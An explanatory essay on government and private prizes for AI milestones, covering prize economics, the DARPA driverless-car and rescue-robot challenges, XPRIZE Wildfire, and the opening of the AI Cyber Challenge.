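# Government prizes for AI milestones and what they reward

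## What an inducement prize is and how it is meant to work

An inducement prize is a sum of money that a sponsor promises to whoever meets a stated goal. In a famous example from 1714, the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument that could measure longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of experiments. He and the officials then disagreed over the conditions of the award, and he received part of the money only in 1773, according to Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas's *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011). Since 2004 governments have also offered prizes for AI systems, including driverless cars and drone swarms that take spoken orders.

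Harrison's dispute was over the winning condition, the written rule for who gets the money. This rule covers the test, the limits on entrants and the judges. A sponsor that writes it badly may have to pay for a machine it cannot use or turn away one it needs.

### How a prize differs from a grant, a contract and an award

Governments pay for new technology in several ways, which differ in when the government pays and who bears the loss if the work fails. A researcher receives a grant before the work starts, based on a proposal, and normally keeps it even if nothing useful comes out. Under a procurement contract, the government picks a supplier, specifies what it must deliver, and pays on delivery or as the work proceeds. A recognition award, such as the Nobel Prize, honours work that is already finished. *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, a 2006 Hamilton Project paper in which Thomas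 Kalil argues for wider use of inducement prizes, distinguishes them from recognition awards on the ground that they are meant to cause the work they reward.

An advance market commitment (AMC), a close relative of the inducement prize, is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a set specification. The buyer fixes the price and quantity, as in Britain's advance purchase of AI chips. A prize pays once for a demonstration, leaving the winner to find customers, while an AMC pays for the units delivered, so the supplier also has to learn to manufacture.

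Economists call grants push funding because they pay for work beforehand. Prizes and AMCs are pull funding because they pay for results. Pull funding shifts the cost of failure to the entrants. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, lists this first among the advantages of government prizes, noting that the agency usually pays only for success and can therefore set ambitious goals. But entrants have to support themselves while they work, and a team without savings or investors may be unable to enter.

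The other standard argument for prizes is that a sponsor needs only to describe success, while a grant-maker has to guess who will succeed and by what method. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, argues that naming the goal and leaving the method open lowers the barriers to entry and brings in unexpected competitors. It also concedes that systematic evidence on additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the prize, is "still emerging". Additionality is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same field would have developed without the prize, and because prizes differ so much that comparisons between them are weak.

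### Threshold prizes and tournaments

A threshold prize pays only if an entrant reaches a fixed standard, while a tournament pays the best entrants regardless of how well they perform. The two work similarly when the field is strong. If no entrant meets the standard, the sponsor of a threshold prize pays nothing, but the sponsor of a tournament still pays for a weak result.

XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million private competition, reached this point in 2026. XPRIZE, a non-profit that has run prize contests for more than 30 years, launched it in April 2023, mostly with money from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, according to Axios' *Xprize launches $11-million contest to transform how world fights wildfires* (2023). One track was for spotting fires from space. The other, with a $5 million purse, was for machines that find and put out fires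 on their own. To win, XPRIZE required a system to detect and suppress a high-risk fire within 10 minutes, somewhere in a difficult area of 1,000 square kilometres, without human control and without touching any decoy fires. The grand prize was $3.5 million, according to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*.

The journalist Omar Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that twenty-nine teams qualified for the autonomous track and five reached the final. Three of the five then pulled out, one of them only hours before its test, and a team formed from two former semi-finalists took one of the vacant places. That left three teams to compete near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. Each had to watch the area for eight hours, during which the organisers could light up to three controlled fires, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). The defence company Anduril failed to detect its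 first two fires and, with less than two hours left, chose to try for a third.

No team won the grand prize. The judges still gave $2.5 million to the three finalists for progress on parts of the task and $1.05 million to five teams in the satellite track, according to the announcement reprinted by MyRadar (2026), one of those five teams. XPRIZE (2026) put the total at $4.55 million; the $1 million difference matches the size of a separate bonus prize for accurate detection. Anduril received $2.2 million. The contest began as a threshold prize but ended partly as a tournament, in which judges paid the best teams even though none had met the threshold.

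This may have been a sensible way to end the contest. Three teams had built working hardware, and a sponsor that awards nothing will attract fewer entrants next time. But the payment also shows future entrants that a sponsor may pay for work that misses the threshold. The Royal Agricultural Society of England was stricter with a gold medal it offered in 1877 for a machine that could cut corn and bind it into sheaves. After a field trial, the judges withheld the medal because no machine, including one from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick, worked well enough. The Society kept the competition open, and McCormick won in 1878 with an improved machine.

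Setting a threshold is risky because the sponsor must choose it before anyone knows what is possible. If the standard is too high, good teams stay away. If it is too low, a team collects the purse early and has no reason to go further. Axios reported that the Wildfire organisers were still working out the details of the test with competitors when they launched the contest. This approach lets a sponsor correct a bad threshold, but it also gives entrants a say in setting it.

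### Overfitting to the test

In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. Similarly, an entrant overfits to prize conditions when it does well on the contest's test by exploiting features of the test that real use does not share. This can happen without cheating, because the entrant has a limited budget and builds for the test that determines the prize money.

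A held-out test, which uses material that entrants never see beforehand, is the usual defence against systems that work only under the test's conditions. If the Wildfire organisers had lit every fire on the same hillside, a team could have pointed its cameras at that hillside, parked its drones beside it and met the 10-minute limit with a system that would be useless anywhere else. In Alaska the organisers hid the fire somewhere in the 1,000 square kilometres, so a team had to watch all of it. They also had volunteers light barbecues and campfires as decoys, so that a system that attacked anything hot would fail.

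Even so, the organisers hid only the location of the fire, not the landscape. Teams surveyed the site before the tests, so a system tuned to the open, thinly populated forest around Nenana could pass there and still fail in a Californian canyon full of houses and chimneys. Organisers can address this by also testing at a second site that they name only at the last moment, but this is expensive with aircraft and live fire. Testing software on hidden material is much cheaper, but each time the organisers report a score, entrants learn a little about what the material contains.

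### A simple model of how much a prize draws out

Economists often start from a very simple contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. There are *n* identical entrants and a purse *V*. The entrants are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about average winnings and would value a one-in-ten chance of $10 at exactly $1. Each decides how much to spend, nobody gets the spending back, and an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everything that all the entrants spend. If one entrant spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, its expected gain is

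V · x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar of spending raises the expected winnings by V · Y/(x + Y)². The entrant goes on adding dollars until the last one brings back exactly one dollar, so that V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Because the entrants are identical, they all settle on the same *x*. The others' spending is then *Y* = (n − 1)x and the total is *nx*. Putting these into the equation gives

x = V(n − 1)/n² for each entrant, and V(n − 1)/n for all of them together.

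For a purse of $1 million the results are as follows.

| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 | $40,000 |
| 20 | $47,500 | $950,000 | $2,500 |

As more entrants compete, total spending rises, each entrant spends less, and expected profits fall almost to zero. Total spending approaches the value of the prize but never exceeds it, so under these assumptions a $1 million prize never buys more than $1 million of work. A sponsor that only wanted effort might as well give grants, so the case for prizes depends on factors the model leaves out.

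The model's largest omission is every reward other than the purse. Winners may gain fame, customers, investors or a government contract, and they can usually patent what they have built. Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018), in *A theory of grand innovation prizes*, point out that mainstream theory treats prizes and patents as substitutes, although large modern prizes typically let the winner have both. If winning a $1 million purse also brings a contract worth $4 million in profit, the entrants behave as though the purse were $5 million, and five of them spend $4 million between them, four times what the sponsor puts up. CSET reports that Mayhem, the system that won the US military's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, later earned a $45 million contract for use across Defense Department networks. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million purse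 of the first X-Prize, for private spaceflight.

The formula also doesn't account for duplicated work. With five entrants, the four losers spend $640,000 of the $800,000. The formula gives the same figure whether all five tried the same approach or each tried a different one. In the first case, most of the money paid for repeated work, while in the second it could have paid to explore possible solutions to a problem that nobody knew how to solve.

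The model also assumes that somebody always wins, with no threshold to meet. If entrants believe there is only an even chance that anyone will meet the standard, and that their own spending will not change those odds, a $1 million purse draws out no more spending than a guaranteed $500,000 would. Real sponsors also sometimes split the purse. KEI's *Annotated Bibliography of Articles and Books on Innovation Prizes* includes laboratory experiments by Sheremeta, Masters and Cason, who found that entrants consistently put in more effort when one winner took everything than when they shared the money in proportion to performance, although theory had seemed to favour sharing.

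### What economists have found

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts as ways to pay for invention. *Prizes vs Patents*, a summary of the later literature, presents the best choice as depending on what the sponsor knows. With a patent, the sponsor doesn't need to know anything about the invention, because the inventor's income depends on how much buyers want it, but the monopoly price shuts out some people who would have paid more than the product costs to make. A prize can avoid the monopoly price, but only if the winner gives up the exclusive right, and the sponsor has to judge what the invention is worth to set the purse. A contract lets the sponsor stop several teams from duplicating each other's work, provided it already knows which team to hire. A prize therefore suits a sponsor that can describe and value the result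 but cannot tell who will reach it. Many AI goals fit this only in part. For example, a government can specify what it wants a driverless car to do more precisely than what would make a language model trustworthy.

The best data on whether prizes produce additional invention come from agriculture. Brunt and colleagues studied the Royal Agricultural Society's annual shows between 1839 and 1939, at which 15,032 inventions competed for prizes and 1,986 received awards. The Society announced its prizes a year ahead, tested reapers on working farms, and used an instrument to measure the pull that ploughs needed. Brunt and colleagues matched the entries to British patents and asked whether a category of machine drew more entries and patents in years when the Society offered more prizes for it.

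Over the whole century, doubling the prize money went with 7% more entrants, and each additional medal with 12% more. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. On average, a cash award came to about a third of the selling price of a single machine, so entrants were hardly competing for the money. Makers could advertise a win as the Society's seal of quality.

The effect of prizes on patents is harder to measure, because the Society may have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy. But between 1856 and 1872 it rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery, one group a year, on a schedule fixed in 1855, so it could not steer them toward busy fields. In those years each extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the category, and a gold medal with 12 to 16% more. Among patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a rough sign of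 quality, the increases were 18% for any medal and 23% for a gold one. Doubling the prize money added less than 1% to the patent count.

Part of that increase could be inventors switching from one kind of machine to another, which would not add to the country's total invention. Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered the shows or patented repeatedly and found no sign that prizes made them switch. They also found a similar rise in patents among inventors who never entered, perhaps because everyone could see from the list of prizes which problems farmers cared about.

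This is the strongest evidence that prizes add something, but it has weak points. Over the full century the effect on patents is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the finding depends on 17 of those years. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years for which its prize lists survive, too few for a precise estimate. Inventors may have held work back until their category's turn came, or taken out patents only to protect machines that rivals were about to inspect. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

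Khan (2015) is much less favourable. *Inventing Prizes* surveyed data from Britain, France and the United States and concluded that administered rewards had several disadvantages in design and practice, which might be inherent to them. Khan's *Prestige and Profit* matched several thousand awards of the Royal Society of Arts to patent records and found that inventors with something valuable to sell typically took out a patent and bypassed the prizes. The rules may account for some of the disagreement, since the Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions and the agricultural society accepted them. But prizes can still lose the entrants who have the best prospects without them. FireSwarm, one of the Wildfire finalists that withdrew, told Mouallem that it had raised investment and wanted to concentrate on getting its product to customers.

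In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied a modern grand prize, the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that exceeded the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon and that a manufacturer could produce commercially. They watched events, interviewed teams and organisers, and ran surveys during the contest. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the prize money. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many respondents said that winning was not an important motive; they wanted publicity, a way into new markets, or fun.

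The totals contradict the simple model and fit the version with other rewards. They are little evidence of how much of the work happened because of the prize, since the study had no comparison group and the entrants included garage inventors and racing enthusiasts, some of whom might have built unusual cars anyway. The study does document well how much work a sponsor has to do after announcing the purse. The organisers began with one class of vehicle and one race, but had to split the field into two divisions and add two more races. Murray told MIT News that officials think "prizes come for free" although running one is expensive. The agricultural society's trials were also expensive, costing about £2,000 a year by 1878, and this was a major reason why it later held fewer competitions.

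### US law and the scale of federal prizes

Two American statutes matter most for government AI prizes. The broader one, 15 U.S.C. 3719, lets the head of any federal agency run prize competitions. Congress passed it in 2010 as part of a law reauthorising the America COMPETES Act. Under this statute, an agency may not announce a prize until it has the money or a written commitment for it, and it may not take rights in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent. The narrower one, 10 U.S.C. 4025, lets the Defense Department award prizes for research, technology and prototypes that could serve military missions. A later bill, the AI Grand Challenges Act, would direct the National Science Foundation to run prizes for AI.

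The federal government spends little on prizes compared with other research funding. CSET counted 814 federal prizes between 2010 and 2020, worth about $243 million in all, or about two cents for every $100 of the $1.3 trillion spent on federal research and development. The National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020) also describes prizes as relatively rare next to grants and contracts. Federal AI and cybersecurity prizes grew from 17, worth $5.8 million, in 2020 to 27, worth $36.1 million, in 2024. The Defense Department ran 19 of those 27 and provided $32.8 million of the prize money. Congress authorized the department to award prizes in 1999, a decade before most other agencies, and its research agency DARPA first did so on a large scale in 2004, for a race between driverless vehicles.

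## Driverless cars and rescue robots: the DARPA challenges of 2004 to 2015

In the defence authorisation act for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the US armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. In 2003, DARPA decided to use its prize authority to speed up work on self-driving vehicles (DARPA, 2006). It held three vehicle contests, and later one for rescue robots.

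| Contest | Purse | Course | Time limit | Rule for winning | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | $1 million | 142 miles of desert | 10 hours | Fastest to finish | 0 of 15 | 7.4 miles |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | $2 million | 132 miles of desert | 10 hours | Fastest to finish | 5 of 23 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | $2 million, $1 million, $500,000 | 60 miles in a staged city | 6 hours | Time and obedience to traffic rules | 6 of 11 | Just over 4 hours |
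| Robotics Challenge finals, 2015 | $2 million, $1 million, $500,000 | Eight tasks at a mock disaster site | 1 hour | Most tasks, then least time | 3 of 23 did all eight | 44 minutes 28 seconds |

### 2004: the race that paid nobody

The first race offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to complete the route within ten hours. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, in a version from April 2003, offered nothing for second place and no contract afterwards. Vehicles had to carry all their own computing and could receive no outside signals except satellite navigation and DARPA's stop command. DARPA told entrants that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could get past every obstruction, so the hard part was making the vehicle drive itself.

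As an unusual protection against overfitting, the chief judge could change the rules at any time, including to exclude an approach that would win the money without showing the intelligent driving DARPA wanted. DARPA's example was an enormous vehicle that travels in a straight line and crushes whatever is in the way. A clause like this protects the sponsor from its own drafting mistakes, but entrants have to trust the judge not to use it against a machine that meets the written condition in an unexpected way.

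Fifteen vehicles set off on 13 March 2004. The Washington Times (2004) reported that eight failed to reach the first mile marker. The causes included stuck brakes, broken axles, rollovers and faulty satellite navigation. One six-wheeled robot got tangled in barbed wire. Sandstorm, a converted Humvee built by Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, performed best, covering 7.4 miles in 25 minutes before it got stuck on a bend.

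*High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004), the Red Team's own account, is the best evidence on what went wrong. DARPA released the route only about three hours before the start, as a file of 2,586 waypoints, each with a speed limit and a corridor width. But the rules banned surveying only in the last two hours before the start, and every team knew roughly which stretch of desert the race would cross. The Red Team mapped about 50,000 square miles, spent about 1,000 hours correcting road data and drove many of the possible routes with satellite receivers. On race morning a program drew a path through DARPA's corridor and 14 people edited it, each taking a stretch. Sandstorm then had only to follow the path and adjust for whatever the maps had missed.

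DARPA had written that future combat vehicles would have to manage without "pre-programmed routes", but the contest allowed teams to program one, and Sandstorm's prepared path helped to end its run. Its lasers detected three fence posts, but the steering software reacted too weakly and the vehicle hit all three. Later it struck a boulder. The prepared path lay about a metre to the left of the road's centre, and the software could leave that path only within a narrow strip, in one place a metre wide. This kept the vehicle off the road even though its sensors had detected it. At the final hairpin, a sharp corner in the prepared path set off a filter that discarded the laser readings. Sandstorm then steered by satellite position alone, cut the corner, dropped its left wheels over the edge and spun its tyres until the crew behind shut it down.

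Sandstorm had rolled over at about 50 miles an hour during testing, and it raced with a slower backup laser. Urmson and colleagues write that the schedule forced them to drop important features and left too little time to check the software.

They also describe a small, clear case of overfitting. The qualifying course required vehicles to stop for a moving obstacle, so the team wrote a simple detector that halted Sandstorm when something blocked its path. Because the detector mistook gentle slopes for obstacles, the team removed it for the race, and Sandstorm ran in the desert without an ability it had used to qualify.

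### 2005: what changed in 19 months

DARPA announced a second race on 8 June 2004, less than three months after the first. It doubled the prize to $2 million and kept the ten-hour limit and the single winner. The race began on 8 October 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132 miles, and all but one of the 23 starters beat the previous year's best distance. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of Sandstorm. A large truck called TerraMax was stopped at sunset for the safety of the crew following it, idled overnight in the desert, and finished the next day. The four other finishers got no prize money. Stine (2009) writes in *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* that DARPA also awarded second and third places, but DARPA's report to Congress records only one prize.

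Part of the improvement came from selection. DARPA received 195 applications, up from 106 the year before. It watched 136 videos, sent staff to test 118 vehicles on a 200-metre course, and brought 43 teams to a speedway for an eight-day trial that included a tunnel blocking satellite signals. The 23 teams that reached the desert were a stronger group than the 15 of 2004. Scores at each stage matched race results well, so DARPA could drop weak entrants early with little risk of losing a winner.

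The larger part came from software and testing. The Stanford team took DARPA's remark about pickup trucks as a sign to focus on the driving software, so it made only modest modifications to its car, a Volkswagen Touareg named Stanley. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, report that they had a complete working system nearly a year before the race and then measured how far it drove between failures that forced a person to take over. That distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles by July 2005, and the car drove the last 418 miles of testing before the qualifying event without such a failure.

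Stanley may have won the race because its software combined laser and camera data. The lasers could identify drivable ground only out to about 25 metres, too short a range for fast driving. The camera covered a much longer range, but its images alone didn't show which ground was safe. So the software used the ground that the lasers had just found drivable to learn what safe ground looked like, then searched the camera image for more of it, relearning as the desert changed. Thrun and colleagues calculate that without the camera, Stanley would have had to stay below 25 miles an hour and would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, possibly behind Sandstorm.

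Entrants also learned from one another. DARPA published the teams' technical papers, which partly addresses the concern, recorded by Stine, that prize competitors keep their knowledge to themselves. Of the 195 applicants, 35 had entered before.

### What the desert rules left out

DARPA supplied the 2005 route as 2,935 waypoints, about one every 72 metres, with corridor widths and speed limits, so the vehicles never had to work out where to go. Thrun and colleagues call the event mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed. For 68% of the distance, Stanley's speed was set by DARPA's limits or by calculations of how fast it could take a bend. It slowed in response to what it sensed only for the rest. The vehicles also didn't have to deal with moving traffic. When one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that the faster could drive round it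 as a stationary obstacle, as Stanley did when it passed Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander at mile 101.5.

DARPA closed a loophole from 2004 by barring teams from the general area of the route from 29 July 2005, so that nobody could drive it beforehand. It kept the two-hour window, which the Red Team again used to prepare a path by hand.

Preparation alone could not have won the race, though. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop near the end of the course, DARPA's corridor matched the real road poorly. Thrun and colleagues found that Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre in the pass, and they think a robot following the waypoints blindly would probably have failed. The race rewarded vehicles that could sense their surroundings, but it never tested them against anything that moved. The Stanford team said openly that Stanley could not drive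 in traffic and that its software could not tell tall grass from rocks. DARPA told Congress that the race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful distances and speeds. That was fair for a marked corridor closed to other traffic, and the same report acknowledged that towns remained a problem.

Running the 2005 contest cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the $2 million prize. More than 200 people worked on it during the last two weeks, including the crews who followed each robot with a remote stop switch.

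### 2007: the Urban Challenge

The third contest added the traffic missing from the earlier ones. Vehicles had to complete 60 miles in under six hours on the streets of a former air base in Victorville, California, among human-driven cars and one another. They had to merge, pass, park and take their turn at junctions. DARPA judged them on how well they followed California's driving rules as well as on time, so a fast car that drove badly could lose.

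DARPA also changed what it gave out in advance. The day before, teams received a sparse map of the road network showing lanes, stop lines and parking areas. The mission itself was a list of checkpoints to visit in order, which a team loaded a few minutes before its car set off. Fourteen people could not redraw a path in that time, and even a good path would have been little use, since a car that had to wait at junctions might run half a minute ahead of or behind its plan. The car had to choose its own route and change it when it met a blocked road. Urmson's *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* describes the winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, as having one planning program for roads and another for open spaces such as parking lots.

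DARPA's prize authority had lapsed, and it planned to award trophies at the Urban Challenge until a senior Pentagon official, Kenneth Krieg, approved cash, New Atlas reported. The first prize was $2 million. DARPA (2006) at first listed $500,000 for second place and $250,000 for third, but it paid double, giving $1 million to Stanford and $500,000 to Virginia Tech, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Before the race, DARPA had also promised 11 teams up to $1 million each for reaching technical milestones, while 78 others got nothing in advance, according to Lockheed Martin's *Philadelphia-Based Autonomous Car Finishes DARPA's International Urban Challenge Competition* (2007). The Urban Challenge therefore mixed push and pull funding, and the milestone payments could have cost DARPA up to $11 million, about three times the total prize money, so it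 was not a clean test of what a prize alone can achieve.

Eleven cars started the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007 and six finished. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes robot traffic jams, the first collision between two driverless cars, and TerraMax nearly driving into a building. DARPA's accounts disagree about the finish. In one, Stanford's car, Junior, crossed the line a minute before Boss, and in another Boss was 19 minutes ahead. The order over the line did not decide the result because the starts were staggered. Officials reviewed run times and infractions overnight before they put Boss first.

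Even this test left out much of what later made commercial service so slow to arrive. It had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the cars' map showed where the stop lines were. The human drivers were professionals working for DARPA, so they were calmer and more predictable than rush-hour drivers. These omissions were reasonable on safety grounds, since no sponsor could put children and cyclists in front of eleven experimental robots.

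### 2015: the rescue robots

DARPA launched its Robotics Challenge in 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, where radiation kept workers away from equipment they needed to reach. The agency wanted a robot that could enter a damaged building made for people and use the tools and controls inside. At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, each of 23 robots had one hour to drive a small utility vehicle to the site, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble and climb a few stairs. Each task was worth one point. Teams had two attempts on successive days, and the better one counted.

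This contest rewarded partial autonomy. Operators sat out of sight of the robot and directed it over a link that DARPA deliberately degraded. Once the robot was indoors, a slow channel stayed open all the time, but the fast one, which carried pictures, worked in one-second bursts with gaps of up to half a minute. An operator who controlled every finger movement would spend most of the hour waiting. Teams did better if the operator could mark a valve on the screen and leave the robot to grip and turn it.

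Three robots scored all eight points, so time decided their order. DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. A walking robot run by the Florida research institute IHMC took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP took 55 minutes and 15 seconds. The University of Bonn's wheeled Momaro scored seven points in only 34 minutes, but it ranked below all three because it had not climbed the stairs and time was only a tiebreaker.

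DRC-Hubo could walk on two legs, but it also had wheels at its knees and feet. It knelt and rolled over flat ground, and stood up to climb. Its designers, led by Jun-Ho Oh, thought two-legged walking was too unreliable to depend on for an hour. Many robots at the finals did fall, often while opening the door or getting out of the vehicle, and a team lost ten minutes if it had to send people in to rescue its robot. Kneeling on wheels also kept DRC-Hubo steady while it turned the valve and held the drill.

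The wheels look like good engineering rather than overfitting, because the flat floors they exploited also exist outside the contest. Power stations and factories have flat floors because people push heavy things across them. They also have stairs and rubble, and DRC-Hubo got past both. The contest did not require wheels, since IHMC's robot walked the whole course, but the tie-break on time rewarded them. The winning margin of about six minutes was smaller than the penalty for a single rescue. Three of the four best robots rolled on wheels or tracks for at least part of the course, and teams that had arrived at the same answer separately were probably responding to a real feature of the problem.

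The course gave more room for overfitting. Seven of the eight tasks were known long in advance and always had a similar layout, so teams built copies and practised on them. Only the surprise task was held out, and on the second day it was moving a plug from one socket to another, a modest change from the known tasks. A full score therefore showed that a robot and its crew could carry out a rehearsed sequence under pressure, but it was much weaker evidence of how they would perform in a building they had never seen.

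Schaft, a Japanese company, scored highest at the trials in December 2013, but Google, which had just bought it, withdrew it from the finals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed Schaft in 2018. Rainbow Robotics, which Oh and colleagues had founded around the Hubo robots, did better, mostly by selling industrial robot arms, and Samsung moved to become its largest shareholder at the end of 2024. None of the finalists became a standard machine for emergency services.

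### From the races to paid rides

Much larger commercial projects followed the vehicle contests. In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired engineers from several of the contest teams. One was Chris Urmson, technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 entry. He later ran the project and in 2017 co-founded Aurora, which builds driverless trucks. Kyle Vogt, who had worked on an entry for the 2004 race as a student at MIT, co-founded Cruise. Jesse Levinson, from the Stanford team, co-founded Zoox, which Amazon bought.

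The challenges also produced a widely used sensor. In the 2005 race, Team DAD, a small entrant run by the founders of the audio company Velodyne, fitted its truck with a spinning laser unit that used 64 sensors to scan the full circle around it. The truck managed only 26 miles. DARPA reported that the team was looking for military customers, but Velodyne instead went into business selling the sensor. Five of the six finishers in 2007 carried one, as did Google's early cars. The $2 million prize went only to the winner and Team DAD placed twelfth, so the prize had little to do with the sensor's success beyond giving the team an occasion to build it.

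Progress was slow after the Urban Challenge. Google's project, renamed Waymo in 2016, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, 13 years later, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Much of that time went into handling rare events that were unlikely to come up in a six-hour race, such as a person running out from behind a van or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way. One such event badly hurt Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

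By 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary way to travel in some cities. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week the previous autumn. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee supervising from the passenger seat.

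Waymo's later success with detailed maps casts some doubt on the criticism that the Red Team overfit to a route file by mapping 50,000 square miles. The criticism was partly right in 2004, because DARPA wanted vehicles for the military, and an army advancing into unfamiliar territory usually can't map it beforehand. But a taxi company drives the same streets every day, so mapping them is practical. Waymo maps a city in detail before it offers rides there, and remote staff advise a car when its software can't determine what to do.

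### Did the races create the industry?

NREC's *Urban Challenge*, from the Carnegie Mellon robotics centre that worked on the winning car, Boss, credits the victory with setting off commercial development of driverless cars and says Boss influenced most of today's large programmes. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* claims that the races built a research community that made fleets of autonomous vehicles a near certainty a decade later. Both organisations have an interest in these claims, and DARPA (2014) concedes that the effects are not easy to quantify.

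Those who hold the opposing view point to how much had been achieved before the challenges. In the mid-1990s Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany had cars driving long distances on motorways with little human help, and in 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for most of a trip across the United States. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by Campbell, How and Murray, who took part in the 2007 race, describes rapid progress over 30 years, most of it before any prize. Sensors and computers were getting cheaper regardless of the prizes. The methods that modern cars use to recognise pedestrians and cyclists depend heavily on deep learning, which took off after 2012 for reasons unrelated to DARPA.

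But the earlier work also suggests that the races mattered. The German and American cars of the 1990s were impressive, yet no company built a driverless taxi business on them. The races added a public test that nobody could dismiss as a staged demonstration, and a group of several hundred people who had built complete systems against a deadline and knew who else was good at it. When Google wanted to start a project, it could hire the leaders of the two best teams. I can imagine a comparable list of people in 2003, but it would have been longer, more scattered and much less tested.

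The races most likely brought the American industry forward by some years rather than creating it, though no one can say how many years. DARPA paid out $5.5 million across the three vehicle contests, while Alphabet and outside investors have put many billions of dollars into Waymo alone. That gap is consistent with the prizes having triggered the later investment, but companies with that much to spend might well have assembled their own teams anyway once sensors and machine learning were good enough.

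What the challenges added is easier to judge against the goal Congress set, which was for a third of the Army's combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The Army did not come close. Oshkosh, the truck maker behind TerraMax, had demonstrated a driverless military supply truck within months of the 2005 race, and DARPA told Congress after the Urban Challenge that deployment on the original timetable was possible. But the technology reached taxi passengers in Phoenix first, because a company could choose mapped streets and good weather and add new areas when it was ready.

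## Finding and fixing software flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, steal data or take control of the machine. Finding these mistakes is slow, even for specialists. The Heartbleed flaw left hundreds of thousands of web servers open to data theft for more than two years before anyone noticed it in 2014. DARPA has run two prize contests for machines that find and repair such flaws without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025.

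Software suits a prize contest better than desert driving does. A desert race costs millions of dollars to stage and tests each vehicle once. Organisers of a software contest can plant dozens of flaws in dozens of programs, so they know where the flaws are and can set every entrant the same ones.

### The 2016 forerunner

In the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines competed for more than eight hours in Las Vegas. Each had to patch weaknesses in its own programs within seconds and find the same weaknesses in its opponents' copies, according to DARPA (2016). Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million, and the next two teams received $1 million and $750,000. A hacking tournament for human experts then invited Mayhem to compete, and the DARPA official in charge of the Cyber Grand Challenge expected it to come last.

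The organisers wrote the software for the 2016 contest specially, so no team could have studied it beforehand, but nobody used it for anything else. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won AIxCC, describes those programs as simplified binaries, meaning compiled code without the readable source. For AIxCC, DARPA switched to the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, which made the test much closer to the work it wanted machines to do.

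### The purse and the final

DARPA paid out most of the $29.5 million AIxCC purse before the final. Seven small companies each received $1 million in push funding to take part. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and the seven finalists received $2 million each. The final was a tournament that paid the remaining $8.5 million to the top three teams, in prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

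ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined the challenge in March 2024 and committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The agency's main concern was ransomware attacks on hospitals.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of the final, drawing on the contest database, the finalists' code and interviews with the teams. Ten of its 21 authors belonged to Team Atlanta, the winner, and the others came from two more finalists and the contractor that ran the event. All seven teams received drafts, and three confirmed the description of their systems. Despite these ties, the paper's main explanation for the ranking gives Team Atlanta's techniques less credit than its scores suggest.

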